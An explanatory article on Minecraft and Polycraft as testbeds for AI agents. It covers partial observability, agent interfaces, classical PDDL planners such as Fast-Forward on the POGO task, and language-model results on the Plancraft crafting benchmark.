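# Minecraft as a test of planning and navigation in AI agents

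## What Minecraft asks of an agent, and what it hides

Minecraft is a video game about digging, building and surviving in a world of cubes. The Swedish company Mojang released it in 2011. It has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers have used Minecraft and modified versions of it, such as Polycraft, to test agents, which are programs that observe a world and choose actions in it. They put an agent in control of a player's character, set a goal such as obtaining a diamond, and record how far it gets.

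A player starts with nothing and must make several tools in the right order before one can mine a diamond, so the agent must plan many steps ahead. Diamonds also lie deep underground, out of sight, so the agent must explore to find them. The agent's score also depends on its interface with the game, which determines what the agent sees, which actions it can call, and how much of the work those actions automate. An agent that receives a list of nearby ores has a far easier job than one that looks at a screen, but both may appear in a table of results as "obtained a diamond".

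### The game

Every position in a Minecraft world holds one block, such as dirt, stone, wood, ore, water, lava or air. The player breaks blocks, carries them and places them elsewhere. In survival mode, which most tests use, the character also has to eat and stay alive. Monsters appear at night and in dark places such as caves. A character that dies drops everything it carried and reappears at its starting point. It then has five minutes to get back to its belongings before they vanish.

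Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks per second, so a full day and night of 20 minutes takes 24,000 ticks. Experimenters choose whether the game keeps running while the model generates a reply. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Minecraft, keeps it running in its main setting, so a zombie can attack before the model has finished replying. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game between the agent's calls.

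Minecraft computes its terrain from a number called the seed. According to the Minecraft Wiki, the same seed always yields the same terrain as long as the generator and the game version stay the same. A world extends 30 million blocks from its centre in each direction, far too much to compute at once, so the game generates it in pieces called chunks as players explore. Each chunk is a column 16 by 16 blocks wide and, in the ordinary world, 384 blocks high, which gives it 98,304 block positions.

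Chunks matter to AI research because the server, the program that runs the world, sends them whole to each player's program, including the ore inside the rock. The screen shows a human player only the surfaces in view, so ore inside solid stone is occluded, meaning hidden behind something solid. But the player's program holds the ore's exact position in memory. All the data in the chunks it has received make up the loaded state. In the set-up that Yi and colleagues describe, the server sends four chunks in each direction around the player. These contain about eight million positions, most of them out of sight at any moment.

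Players use materials to make tools, which let them collect further materials. Mining diamond, for example, requires at least an iron pickaxe, which is made from three iron ingots and two sticks. Ingots come from smelting iron ore in a furnace, and a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone, which players get by mining stone. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe (three cobblestone, two sticks), and mining stone requires a wooden one (three planks, two sticks). All three pickaxes require a crafting table, made from four planks. An agent that plans backwards from the goal will cut three logs, mine eleven pieces of cobblestone and three of iron ore, and find fuel for the furnace. An agent that works forwards without counting may have the iron it needs but no wood left for the pickaxe's handle.

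This order of acquisition is the technology chain, and it continues past the diamond. With a diamond pickaxe, the player can mine obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets lava. An obsidian frame makes a portal to the Nether, a second world full of lava, where the player must find a fortress and kill creatures called blazes for the rods they drop. The player combines powder from these rods with pearls from another monster, the enderman, to make "eyes of ender". A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure in the ordinary world, and twelve eyes complete the portal inside it. That portal leads to the Ender Dragon. The credits roll after the player kills it, but Minecraft has no compulsory goal and play can continue indefinitely.

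Most benchmarks check milestones, such as the first iron ingot, rather than scoring only the end of the chain. Yi and colleagues count 22 milestones between collecting the first wood and activating the End portal. In a task from Xie and colleagues, the agent starts empty-handed and has ten hours to defeat the dragon, with 76 checkpoints on the way.

### Acting on what one has seen

An agent that cannot see the whole state of its world, and must act on what it has observed so far, works under partial observability. The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research to AI. It has six parts, here with their meaning in Minecraft:

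- *S*, the states. One state is a complete description of the world at one moment: every block, every creature, the player's position, health and inventory.
- *A*, the actions, such as stepping forward or hitting a block.
- *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- *R(s, a)*, the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, for instance a point for reaching a milestone.
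- *Ω*, the possible observations, such as all the images that could appear on the screen.
- *O(s′, a, o)*, the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*.

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later reward counting for somewhat less. If each observation revealed the complete state, the last two parts would be unnecessary, and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

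When observations reveal less, the agent needs a memory. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot which reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. One Minecraft tunnel looks much like another too. Their remedy is the belief state *b*, which gives each possible state of the world a probability in view of everything the agent has done and seen. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent computes a new belief *b′* from the old one:

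$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the chance that the world is now in state *s′*, given what the agent believed before and what it did. The factor *O* weights this chance by how well *s′* fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief state contains all the useful information from the agent's past, so two agents with the same belief state can do equally well even if their histories differ.

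Suppose an agent knows that a single diamond ore lies either in region A or in region B, two equal volumes of rock, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It digs a tunnel that exposes 30% of A and finds nothing. The tunnel would find nothing with probability 0.7 if the ore were in A and with probability 1 if it were in B, so the overall chance of finding nothing was 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. The probability for A therefore falls to 0.35/0.85, about 0.41, and the probability for B rises to about 0.59. In the formula, the sum stays at 0.5 for each region because digging does not move the ore, *O* is 0.7 for A and 1 for B, and the denominator is 0.85.

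If digging takes equally long in A and B, the agent should stay in A. A second tunnel through a fresh 30% of A finds the ore with probability 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A first tunnel through 30% of B has the same chance, so walking there would only waste time. This holds only if the agent remembers which rock it has already opened. If it has kept only the two probabilities for A and B and digs at random in A, it will partly go over old ground, and its chance drops to 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.12. To decide where to dig next, the agent needs the full belief state, which covers every position where the ore could be.

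Digging the tunnel removed rock, wore down the pickaxe and used up ticks, but the agent also learned something about where the ore is not. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP has no separate class of information-gathering actions, because in general every action both changes the world and provides information. A good agent weighs both effects, and may climb a hill to see more of the terrain even if the climb brings it no closer to its goal.

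No agent can calculate a probability for every possible arrangement of Minecraft's millions of blocks, so agents use substitutes such as a partial map, written notes or the record of a conversation with a language model. Yi and colleagues' software, for example, marks each position as a known block, known air or unknown. These labels are much coarser than probabilities, but they distinguish positions the agent has seen to be empty from positions it has not looked at.

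### Planning, navigating and searching

A run can end without a diamond for different reasons. The agent may have failed at planning (ordering steps that depend on one another) and reached the ore with a stone pickaxe, which can't mine diamond. It may have failed at navigation (getting from one place to another over terrain with cliffs, water and lava). Or it may have failed at searching, and never found a diamond even though it had the right tool and could cross the terrain.

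Planning and navigation failures show up differently. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes an example of each from a system that learns from its own failures, in which a language model plans and a separate program carries out the steps. When crafting fails because there is no crafting table, the system inserts the missing step into the rest of the plan. When the character keeps moving near a target block but its inventory does not change, the system classes this as a navigation failure, and the remedy is to clear the obstructing blocks or take another route. The paper also reports that failures on long tasks often come from execution errors like these, not from the language model misunderstanding the goal.

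Searching is harder to pick out because it looks like walking and digging. One way to isolate it is to compare parts of the technology chain by how hard their targets are to find. Yi and colleagues divide the chain into four phases. In the first, wood and stone are visible from the surface. In the second, iron and diamond are out of sight underground, and diamond is also rare. In the third, the agent has to find a fortress in the Nether, and in the fourth, a buried stronghold. An agent that plans and walks well but searches badly should do well in the first phase and stall soon after.

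Experimenters can also remove one of the three demands. If they tell the agent where the diamond is, it no longer has to search but still has to get there. Xie and colleagues split the chain into eight stages and prepare the world for each. One stage begins with a lit Nether portal and suitable equipment, so they can test how an agent copes with the Nether even if it cannot make an iron pickaxe.

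### From small mazes to open terrain

The idea of using Minecraft to test AI came partly from robotics, where robots are expensive and experiments are slow. In *Minecraft as an Experimental World for AI in Robotics* (2015), Aluru, Tellex and colleagues proposed the game as a cheaper place to try out algorithms. Their group at Brown University wrote BurlapCraft, a modification that connects Minecraft to a library of planning and learning programs. It represents the surroundings as a list of objects (the agent, the blocks, the rooms, the inventory) and gives the agent eight actions, such as moving forward, rotating left and destroying a block. The group ran its tests in five small "dungeons".

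Two of these were the same maze, 14 by 14 blocks, except that in the second the agent had to destroy six blocks to reach the goal. Standard search algorithms solved the first version in less than a millisecond but ran out of memory on the second. The agent could move the six blocks to any of the maze's 90 walkable cells, which multiplies the number of states by 622,614,630. Nothing in the maze was hidden from the agent, so the difficulty came entirely from the freedom to rearrange the world. In June of that year, Brown CS News (2015) quoted Stefanie Tellex, one of the researchers: "If you can do all of Minecraft you could solve anything."

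Microsoft, which had bought Mojang in 2014, followed with Project Malmo, a platform for general use. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues presented it in 2016, in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, as a base for experiments from navigation and survival to collaboration. Microsoft released it as open source that July, after a private trial with a small group of computer scientists (Linn 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*). It consists of a modification for the Java version of the game and code through which agents sense and act (Microsoft, *Project Malmo*). The exercises in Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial* begin on an empty flat field, go on to lava pits and mazes, and later switch on Minecraft's normal terrain by changing one line of code.

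Malmo's mazes are guaranteed to have a path from start to goal, but generated terrain has no such guarantee. The nearest diamond may be 20 blocks away or 200, and the agent must decide when to give up on a cave. It can also tunnel through a hill, bridge a ravine or stack blocks to climb a cliff, so a route is partly something the agent builds, which takes time and materials.

Generated terrain also makes it harder for agents to succeed by memory. In *Malmö*, an introduction to the platform, Pilgrim (2016) warned that an AI system trained on too little variety will fit its training environment too closely and fail after trivial changes. Experimenters can easily generate a new landscape by changing the seed, or reuse a seed to test two agents on identical ground. But if a benchmark never varies its seed and its agents can learn from one run to the next, the world is in effect a large fixed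 maze that they can memorize.

A test set in varied landscapes does not necessarily measure varied abilities. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) surveyed Malmo and about a dozen similar platforms and asked whether their tasks covered general abilities. They described the set as an unstructured collection with no clear criteria for including or weighting tasks. Katja Hofmann, one of the co-authors, had helped build Malmo.

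### Three kinds of interface

Malmo already left experimenters to decide what the agent should perceive. One option returns the names of the blocks around the player as text, so an agent at the edge of a lava pit can read "lava" and "obsidian" from a list. According to the tutorial, this "arguably constitutes cheating", since the aim is agents that decide purely from what they see. The tutorial also shows how to switch on video. Researchers have since settled on three broad approaches.

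In the first, the agent receives a symbolic description of the world, meaning text or data such as block names and coordinates, and chooses from a short list of well-defined actions. BurlapCraft worked this way, as do the tests in Polycraft. This approach suits classical planning programs, which need a formal statement of each action's preconditions and effects, commonly written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It also keeps errors of vision and movement from distorting a test of planning. But whoever writes the description decides which facts matter, and may include things a player could not see.

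The second approach gives the agent a player's screen and controls. The agent in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) receives the image a human player would see, including the health and hunger indicators and the row of items in hand, and acts twenty times a second with 20 buttons and small mouse movements. When a menu is open, mouse movements shift a cursor instead of the camera, so the agent has to point and click even to craft a stick. The research platform MineRL, which includes recordings of human play, also takes this approach. Language models are too slow to choose an action every tick, so Xie and colleagues let them hold keys down for up to 400 ticks before receiving a new screenshot. Like a human player, an agent with this interface knows only what it has seen. But a poor score may result from poor perception or slow control, and reveal little about the agent's planning.

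In the third approach, a language model writes code or calls ready-made commands, and the software controls the character. Many such agents rely on Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft player. Its users add semantic tools, which are commands such as "mine this block type" that cover many small actions. When the model calls one, code written by people picks a target, plans a route, walks there and digs, so the model can work on the long technology chain without steering every step. Yi and colleagues object that such a tool is part of the agent because it makes decisions, often by consulting the loaded state. The command can then lead straight to an ore that neither the model nor its character has seen.

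An agent can also combine these approaches. The agent in *Mine Odyssey* (2026) looks at screenshots, moves the character through program commands and operates menus with a simulated keyboard and mouse. Xie and colleagues run the same tasks through three interfaces. The first uses the screen, keyboard and mouse. The second provides basic tools, which replace the image with simple queries about the surroundings and let the agent move, mine a block or craft a recipe by command. The third provides macro tools, which give access to the loaded state, including objects hidden from view, and automate whole activities such as pathfinding, batch collection and the fight against the dragon.

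## Planning in designed arenas with Polycraft and symbolic planners

Benchmarks such as MineRL, in which the agent plays from the screen, combine image recognition, fine control, partial observability and long-term planning. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that combining them makes progress on any one hard to measure. The remedy is a simpler test, with a symbolic description of the world, actions such as "craft a stick" that work whenever their preconditions hold, and an arena built by the experimenters. If an agent fails such a test, the most likely cause is bad planning.

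In a designed arena, unlike in generated terrain, the designer also knows whether a task has a solution and roughly how many steps it takes. The designer can therefore compare the agent's plan with a good one, or set an impossible task and see whether the agent notices. But a well-chosen description of the task can leave the agent very little to plan.

### The Polycraft World AI Lab

Polycraft World is a Minecraft modification originally made to teach materials science and polymer chemistry. It adds more than 5,000 materials, items and machines. Goss, Steininger and colleagues, mostly at the University of Texas at Dallas, turned it into a test platform for AI agents, which they describe in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work under SAIL-ON, a programme on how agents cope with unfamiliar rule changes.

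An agent for PAL can be a program in any language that can open a network connection. It sends commands as lines of plain text, one per tick, and PAL answers each with a block of structured text that gives the result, the cost and whether the agent has reached the goal. For example, `SELECT_ITEM minecraft:iron_pickaxe` puts a pickaxe in the character's hand at a cost of 120. The commands fall into four groups:

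- Movement. `MOVE` takes the character one block in any of eight directions, `TURN` rotates it in steps of 15 degrees, and `TP_TO` teleports it to a given position.
- Interaction. `BREAK_BLOCK`, `PLACE`, `CRAFT`, `TRADE` and similar commands change the world. Each has preconditions, so `BREAK_BLOCK` works only on the block directly in front of the character.
- Sensing. `SENSE_SCREEN` returns an image, `SENSE_INVENTORY` and `SENSE_RECIPES` return lists, and `SENSE_ALL` returns a symbolic map together with the inventory and the recipes.
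- Game control, including `GIVE_UP`.

Goss and colleagues set the costs by estimating how complex each action is, so a recipe with more ingredients costs more to craft. Teleporting ten blocks costs ten times as much as walking one, so an agent saves nothing on distance by teleporting, but it doesn't have to find a path. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), which also tries to measure the complexity of a PAL task, gives an example of the scoring: 256,000 points for completing the task, minus 100 for each block walked and 5,000 for each tree felled. Walking 2,560 blocks would use up the whole reward.

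A game ends when the agent succeeds, gives up, runs out of time (300 seconds by default) or passes a total cost of 1,000,000. A program called the tournament manager starts the modified Minecraft, loads the first game from a file and launches the agent. When a game ends, the manager loads the next one. A separate process logs every step and stops the tournament if nothing has happened for five times the maximum length of a game.

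Goss and colleagues supply 547 scenarios, each in three versions generated from different seeds, with 100 games per version. All 164,100 games are variations on two tasks, a planning task called POGO and a navigation task called HUGA. On one desktop computer, PAL reached about 550 ticks per second when agents used only symbolic observations and 73 when they requested a screenshot in the default format after every action, compared with 20 in ordinary Minecraft.

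### POGO and the Fast-Forward planner

In POGO, the agent must make a pogo stick. It starts in a 30-by-30-block field with unbreakable walls, five trees and a crafting table. It cuts down trees for wood, turns the wood into planks and sticks, and builds a tree tap from them. Then it places the tap against a standing tree, collects rubber, and crafts the pogo stick from rubber, sticks and planks. According to *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset built on POGO, a solution takes roughly 60 actions, counting a move of any distance as one action.

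The agent that Goss and colleagues built for POGO needs no training. Instead, a person describes the task in two PDDL files. The domain file defines the possible actions, and the problem file lists what exists at the start and states the goal. A general-purpose planner called Fast-Forward (FF) reads both files and returns a sequence of high-level actions such as "get wood block". Ordinary code then turns each action into commands, for example three steps forward, a left turn and a hit on the tree. Because the planner works with high-level actions, the agent can handle changes in the positions of the trees and crafting table.

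Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, print a full PDDL domain for a similar pogo-stick task in a two-dimensional grid. In a simplified version of their notation, two of POGO's actions look like this:

```
(:action get_log
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (>= (trees) 1)
  :effect (and (decrease (trees) 1)
               (increase (logs) 1)))

(:action make_tap
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (>= (sticks) 1)
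                     (>= (planks) 5))
  :effect (and (increase (taps) 1)
               (decrease (sticks) 1)
               (decrease (planks) 5)))
```

Here `(trees)` is the number of trees standing and `(logs)` the number of logs the agent carries. An agent can get a log as long as one tree remains, and afterwards the field has one tree fewer. A tree tap takes five planks and a stick, a recipe that also appears in the platform's code repository, *PAL* by StephenGss. The other recipes turn one log into four planks and two planks into four sticks. The pogo stick takes one sack of rubber, two planks and four sticks. (The printed command for it fills only eight of the grid's nine positions, and the fourth stick is the obvious missing piece.)

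FF starts from the initial state and tries out actions until it reaches the goal. To avoid trying every possible sequence, it estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier problem that ignores every `decrease`, so nothing is ever used up. In this relaxed problem no action can do any harm, as *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains, and a program can solve it quickly. The estimate is the number of actions in the relaxed solution. The first version of FF handled only true-or-false facts, and *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) extends the method to quantities such as the number of planks.

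At the start of POGO, the relaxed solution has seven steps: get a log, make planks twice from that one log, make sticks, make the tap, get rubber, and craft the pogo stick. The real task needs eleven steps. The tap and the pogo stick together use five sticks, which take two batches and four planks to make. The tap uses another five planks and the pogo stick two, so the agent needs eleven planks, or three logs. The table follows FF's method by hand and treats the walk to a tree or to the crafting table as part of each action.

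| Step | Action | Logs | Planks | Sticks | Estimated steps left | True steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 | get log | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | craft planks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | get log | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | craft planks | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | craft sticks | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | craft tree tap | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | get log | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
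| 8 | craft planks | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | craft sticks | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | get rubber | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | craft pogo stick | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

FF moves to a new state only when that state's estimate is lower than the current one. If no single action achieves this, it searches two actions ahead, then three, and so on, a procedure called enforced hill-climbing. At step 5 the estimate is 3, because six planks and four sticks look like enough for both the tap and the pogo stick. Making the tap then uses up most of the planks, and the estimate rises to 5. FF must search four actions ahead, to step 9, to find a state with an estimate below 3. To keep these searches small, it tries only "helpful" actions, roughly those that the relaxed solution would take first.

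The method can run into dead ends. If only one tree is left and the agent still needs its wood to make the tap, the task is impossible, because felling the tree leaves nothing to tap. FF doesn't detect this at first, because in the relaxed problem the tree is still standing after the agent has taken the log. It recognizes the dead end only once the tree is gone and even the relaxed problem has no solution. If hill-climbing gets stuck, FF starts again with a slower, complete search. According to *The FF Planning System* (2011), FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the international planning competition in 2000.

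Goss and colleagues give no success rate for their POGO agent, so their paper shows that a planner can drive PAL but not how reliably. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because the arena holds only a handful of relevant things and the domain file already states that a tap on a tree yields rubber. Once a person has written that down, a method from 2000 can work out the rest. POGO would be much harder for an agent that had to discover the tap's use for itself.

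### HUGA and its image-based agent

HUGA, short for hunter-gatherer, tests navigation. Its 32-by-32-block arena has four 14-by-14 rooms connected by several passages. The agent starts in the bottom-left room. It must find a green object called the MacGuffin in the top-left room, pick it up by walking into it, and place it on a blue target in the bottom-right room.

Goss and colleagues built an agent for this task that learns from images. It uses deep Q-networks, a technique from 2013 in which a neural network takes in a picture and estimates the future reward of each possible action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The picture was a screenshot reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. The team trained two networks of the same design, one to find the MacGuffin and one to find the target, and the program switched to the second when the agent picked up the MacGuffin.

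They generated 1,000 versions of the arena, with different passages and different colours on the walls and floors. They trained the agent on 618 of them and drew the tests from the other 382. The agent had to complete each half of the task within 450 actions, and it succeeded in about 94% of tests.

Because the test layouts were new, the networks could not have succeeded by memorizing a single maze. But the MacGuffin was always in the same room and the target always in another, so the networks could learn where to head. The limit also allowed a great deal of wandering, since a direct route between the rooms takes a few dozen moves. Goss and colleagues give no success rate for an agent that moves at random. The networks had no memory and based each decision on the current screenshot alone. Kaelbling and colleagues described this weakness in the corridor robot, and it matters in a world where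 many places look alike. The 94% success rate suggests that it seldom caused failures in HUGA.

This is an old agent on a small map by current standards, and its score is mainly of historical interest. Later versions of the task are harder, with traps, locked doors, three to five passages in shifting positions, and other characters that help or hinder the agent.

### How much the arenas hide

Goss and colleagues write that Polycraft worlds, like the real one, "are only partially observable". This is doubtful for the first POGO arena, which is a single open field. Their main text describes `SENSE_ALL` as returning all the information about the current state of the environment except the screen image. That includes the blocks, the inventory and the position and actions of every other character. The supplement is worded more narrowly, "all observable blocks around the player's position", but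 does not define "observable" by distance or line of sight. The two texts also contradict each other on a variant of the command, `SENSE_ALL NONAV`. According to the main text, it adds the attributes of every block, but according to the supplement, it omits information that non-navigating agents don't need.

Goss and colleagues state that their POGO agent's planner requires knowledge of the items available on the map. Classical planners generally treat a problem file as complete, so anything missing from it is taken not to exist. The file cannot mark a fact as unknown or represent a belief state.

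HUGA's walls hide the other rooms from an agent that relies on screenshots. But Goss and colleagues say the same commands are available in every task, so another agent could presumably request the symbolic map instead. The designer's choice of sensing command therefore partly determines how much the arena hides from an agent.

In later versions of POGO, the main field contains five trees, four blocks of diamond and four of platinum, two traders, a chest with a key in it, and a rival called the Pogoist that competes for the same resources. The pogo stick requires diamond and titanium, and the agent gets titanium by trading platinum. The field has one or two side rooms of up to 16 by 16 blocks, one of which contains a safe with more diamond. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, the sensing commands now cover only the room the agent is in, and the goals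 and inventories of the other characters are hidden.

The arena is partially observable, but on a small scale. It has up to 1,292 floor positions, 900 of them in the main field, so up to about 30% of the floor is hidden from the agent at the start. The agent can learn what is in a side room by entering it and calling one command, and it never needs to do so if the rival leaves enough trees and diamonds. By comparison, an agent searching for ore in ordinary Minecraft faces millions of hidden positions.

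The rival Pogoist and the traders affect planning more than the closed doors do. If the Pogoist takes the last diamond in the field, a plan that was sound when the agent made it fails. When no plan exists, an agent built on a classical planner needs a rule from outside the planner, such as fetching the key and looking in the next room. PAL makes planning easier than it is in real play because the game advances only when the agent acts, so the other characters cannot move while the planner is searching.

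### Planners with complete information in large worlds

POGO's problem file can be short because its author leaves out whatever is irrelevant. Hill and colleagues tested what happens when the file lists every block. Their software reads all the blocks within a set distance of the agent's starting point and writes the PDDL files automatically, so the planner has complete information about that area. The software can then carry out the resulting plan in Minecraft to check it.

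The benchmark has 15 tasks, from walking to a given spot to building a log cabin, each in three versions. The easy version contains little beyond what the task requires and is 13 blocks square for most tasks. The medium version adds some irrelevant blocks. The hard version usually puts the same task in a small village, in a space 71 blocks square, with more than 1,000 blocks on top of the ground. The hard version of the cabin task has more than 5,000. Hill and colleagues also simplified the game by making the ground flat, removing monsters, and letting the agent break any block without a tool.

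They tried two established planners, Fast Downward, which works with true-or-false facts, and ENHSP-20, which also handles numbers. Each run had 128 virtual processor cores, 250 gigabytes of memory and two hours. Of the 45 tasks, Fast Downward solved five and ENHSP-20 solved three of the same five, all in the easy version:

| Easy task | Actions in a human solution | Fast Downward | ENHSP-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
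| Walk to a spot | 5 | 30 seconds | solved |
| Pick up a diamond | 6 | 4 minutes | solved in about two hours |
| Pick up a log | 3 | 4 minutes | solved |
| Place a log | 3 | 16 minutes | out of time |
| Find a plank and place it | 16 | 19 minutes | out of time |

When Fast Downward failed, it had usually run out of memory before it began to search. Like most planners, it first grounds the problem, replacing the variables in each action with particular objects. In the version of the benchmark without numbers, every coordinate and item count is also an object. The action for breaking the grass block to the north has nine variables: the agent, the block, five coordinates, and the number of grass blocks carried before and after. On a field of 169 grass blocks, with 13 possible coordinates and counts from 0 to 64, that allows 169 × 13⁵ × 65² combinations, about 265 billion. A planner can rule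 out most of them without listing each one, because the coordinates have to match. Even so, Hill and colleagues found that preparation time grew exponentially with the size of the world. ENHSP-20 got through this stage on nearly all the easy and medium tasks, but then usually searched until it reached the two-hour limit.

Hill and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first was task scoping, an algorithm that removes provably irrelevant objects. It removed none, and planning was no faster. They could not use it on the hard tasks, which have the most clutter, because it needs a grounded problem to start from. The second was Powerlifted, a planner that skips grounding. It used up all 250 gigabytes on every easy task.

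A human player can complete the hard version of the walking task in 25 actions without thinking about most of the village, but neither planner got as far as searching for a route. Aluru and colleagues had already found in 2015 that six movable blocks were enough to overwhelm standard search algorithms. Hill and colleagues' planners failed even on tasks where the agent didn't need to move anything, because they had to process every block as an object.

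This is evidence that success in POGO is not a pure measure of planning. Part of the work is deciding that five trees and a table matter and that hundreds of grass blocks do not, and a person did that when writing the files. However, the result covers only a few general-purpose planners and one way of writing Minecraft in PDDL. Hill and colleagues represent walking one block at a time, while the POGO agent treats "get wood block" as a single action and leaves the walking to other code. A description like the POGO agent's would make many of their tasks much smaller, but a person would have to design that too.

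### Crafting alone in Plancraft

Another way to keep the description small is to remove the terrain. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) keeps only Minecraft's crafting screen and uses it to test language models. The agent starts with a set of items and must craft a target item, such as a green bed. It has two basic actions, moving items between numbered slots and smelting them. To craft something, it places the ingredients in a three-by-three grid, often in a set pattern, and takes the product from the output slot. The agent sees every slot, its actions have predictable effects, and nothing else changes the inventory. Each task also includes 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items.

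Even this small world is awkward for PDDL planners. Dagan and colleagues point out that many of them, including Fast Downward, do not support actions with variable quantities, and that 976 items, 46 slots and stacks of up to 64 make a very large number of states. They therefore wrote their own planner, which searches over recipes instead of single moves. They discarded tasks whose planner solution exceeded 30 steps, the limit they set for agents. They also measure agents' efficiency against the planner's plans, although these are not always the shortest possible.

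They tested the models with five sets of tools. Four of these build on one another: the models first had only the two basic actions, then could also write down their thoughts, then look up the exact recipe for any item, and finally declare a task impossible. The remaining set, which only some of the models received, let them write down thoughts and declare a task impossible but not look up recipes. The table gives the share of solvable tasks that three of the models completed from a text description as they gained one tool after another:

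| Tools | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move and smelt | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| + write down thoughts | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| + look up recipes | 67% | 52% | 23% |
| + declare impossible | 65% | 48% | 20% |

Recipe lookup made by far the largest difference, so many of the earlier failures came from not knowing the recipes. With lookup, Llama 70B completed every task that needed only smelting, 80% of those that needed only one kind of crafting recipe, and 42% of those that combined several kinds. The model could look up each recipe, so missing knowledge cannot explain that drop. The remaining difficulty was putting the steps in order and the items in the right slots, which is close to what a planning test should measure. These models are now well behind the best, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison shows how a small arena can be used to test knowledge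 and planning separately.

Plancraft also supports the argument for describing the world in text. Its tasks have a second version that shows the agent the same information as a picture of the crafting screen. With only the basic actions, gpt-4o-mini's score fell from 7% to 2% when pictures replaced text, and Gemma 27B's fell from 12% to zero. Llama 70B cannot read images, so Dagan and colleagues trained a separate program to turn the pictures into text for it, and its score fell from 18% to 13%. On a test that used only pictures, several of these models would have appeared unable to plan.

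About 17% of the tasks in Plancraft have no solution, because Dagan and colleagues removed key materials from the inventory. Giving up is the right answer on these tasks, whereas an agent that gives up in generated terrain may not have looked far enough. They measure how well agents recognize impossible tasks by the F1 score, which combines how often an agent is right when it declares a task impossible with the share of impossible tasks it identifies. Llama 70B scored 0.71 with recipe lookup and 0.45 without it. An agent that declared every task impossible would score about 0.29 on the test set, where 20 of the 117 tasks are unsolvable.

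Several smaller models did little better than that. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, and its success on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12% when it had the option to give up. In one example, it looked up the recipe for a glazed tile, which required smelting a single item it was carrying, then declared the task impossible.

Since then, researchers have used Plancraft mainly to compare ways of organizing several language-model agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), every multi-agent design performed 39% to 70% worse on it than a single agent with the same total computing budget, though teams did much better than a single agent on a set of financial tasks. Crafting is probably a poor fit for teamwork because each step depends on the exact state of one shared inventory. *Agents that Matter* (2026) also uses Plancraft and splits the tools between roles. One agent can move items,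 another can smelt, a third can do both, and only a "validator" can declare a task impossible.

Researchers have also changed how they count success. Dagan and colleagues exclude unsolvable tasks from the success rate and report them separately. The check described in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) combines solvable and unsolvable tasks in one score. An agent passes if it ends with the target item in its inventory or correctly declares the task impossible, and the check does not grade its explanation. An agent that immediately gave up on every task in the full test set would score about 17% under this rule and zero under Dagan and colleagues' success rate.

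## Playing from the screen with keyboard and mouse

The planners in Polycraft received the layout of the arena and a list of recipes, and only had to put the steps in order. A human player has to recognize a cow or iron ore on the screen, get to it, and remember where it was after turning away. The argument for testing agents from the screen is that these tasks make up much of the problem, and an agent that reads block names from a list skips them.

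In *MCU*, the Minecraft Universe benchmark (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents observe the game only through a 640 by 360 pixel image and act through keys, clicks and mouse movements. They must read even their own health and inventory from the image.

Looking around takes time under these rules. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), which models play from the screen as a POMDP, limits camera movements to 10 degrees per tick. Turning around therefore takes 18 ticks, nearly a second, and the agent then needs memory to know what was in front of it before the turn.

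Using a player's controls also lets researchers compare agents with people directly and train them on recordings of human play. But an agent that can plan may still fail because it sees or steers poorly, so researchers have often made the game easier, and each such change affects what a score means.

### From recorded play to diamond tools

*MineRL* (2019) is a large collection of recordings of people playing Minecraft, made for training agents. It came with six tasks. One is chopping down trees, and another is reaching a random location across generated terrain. In each of the other four, the agent starts empty-handed in a random place and must obtain one item (cooked meat, a bed, an iron pickaxe or a diamond).

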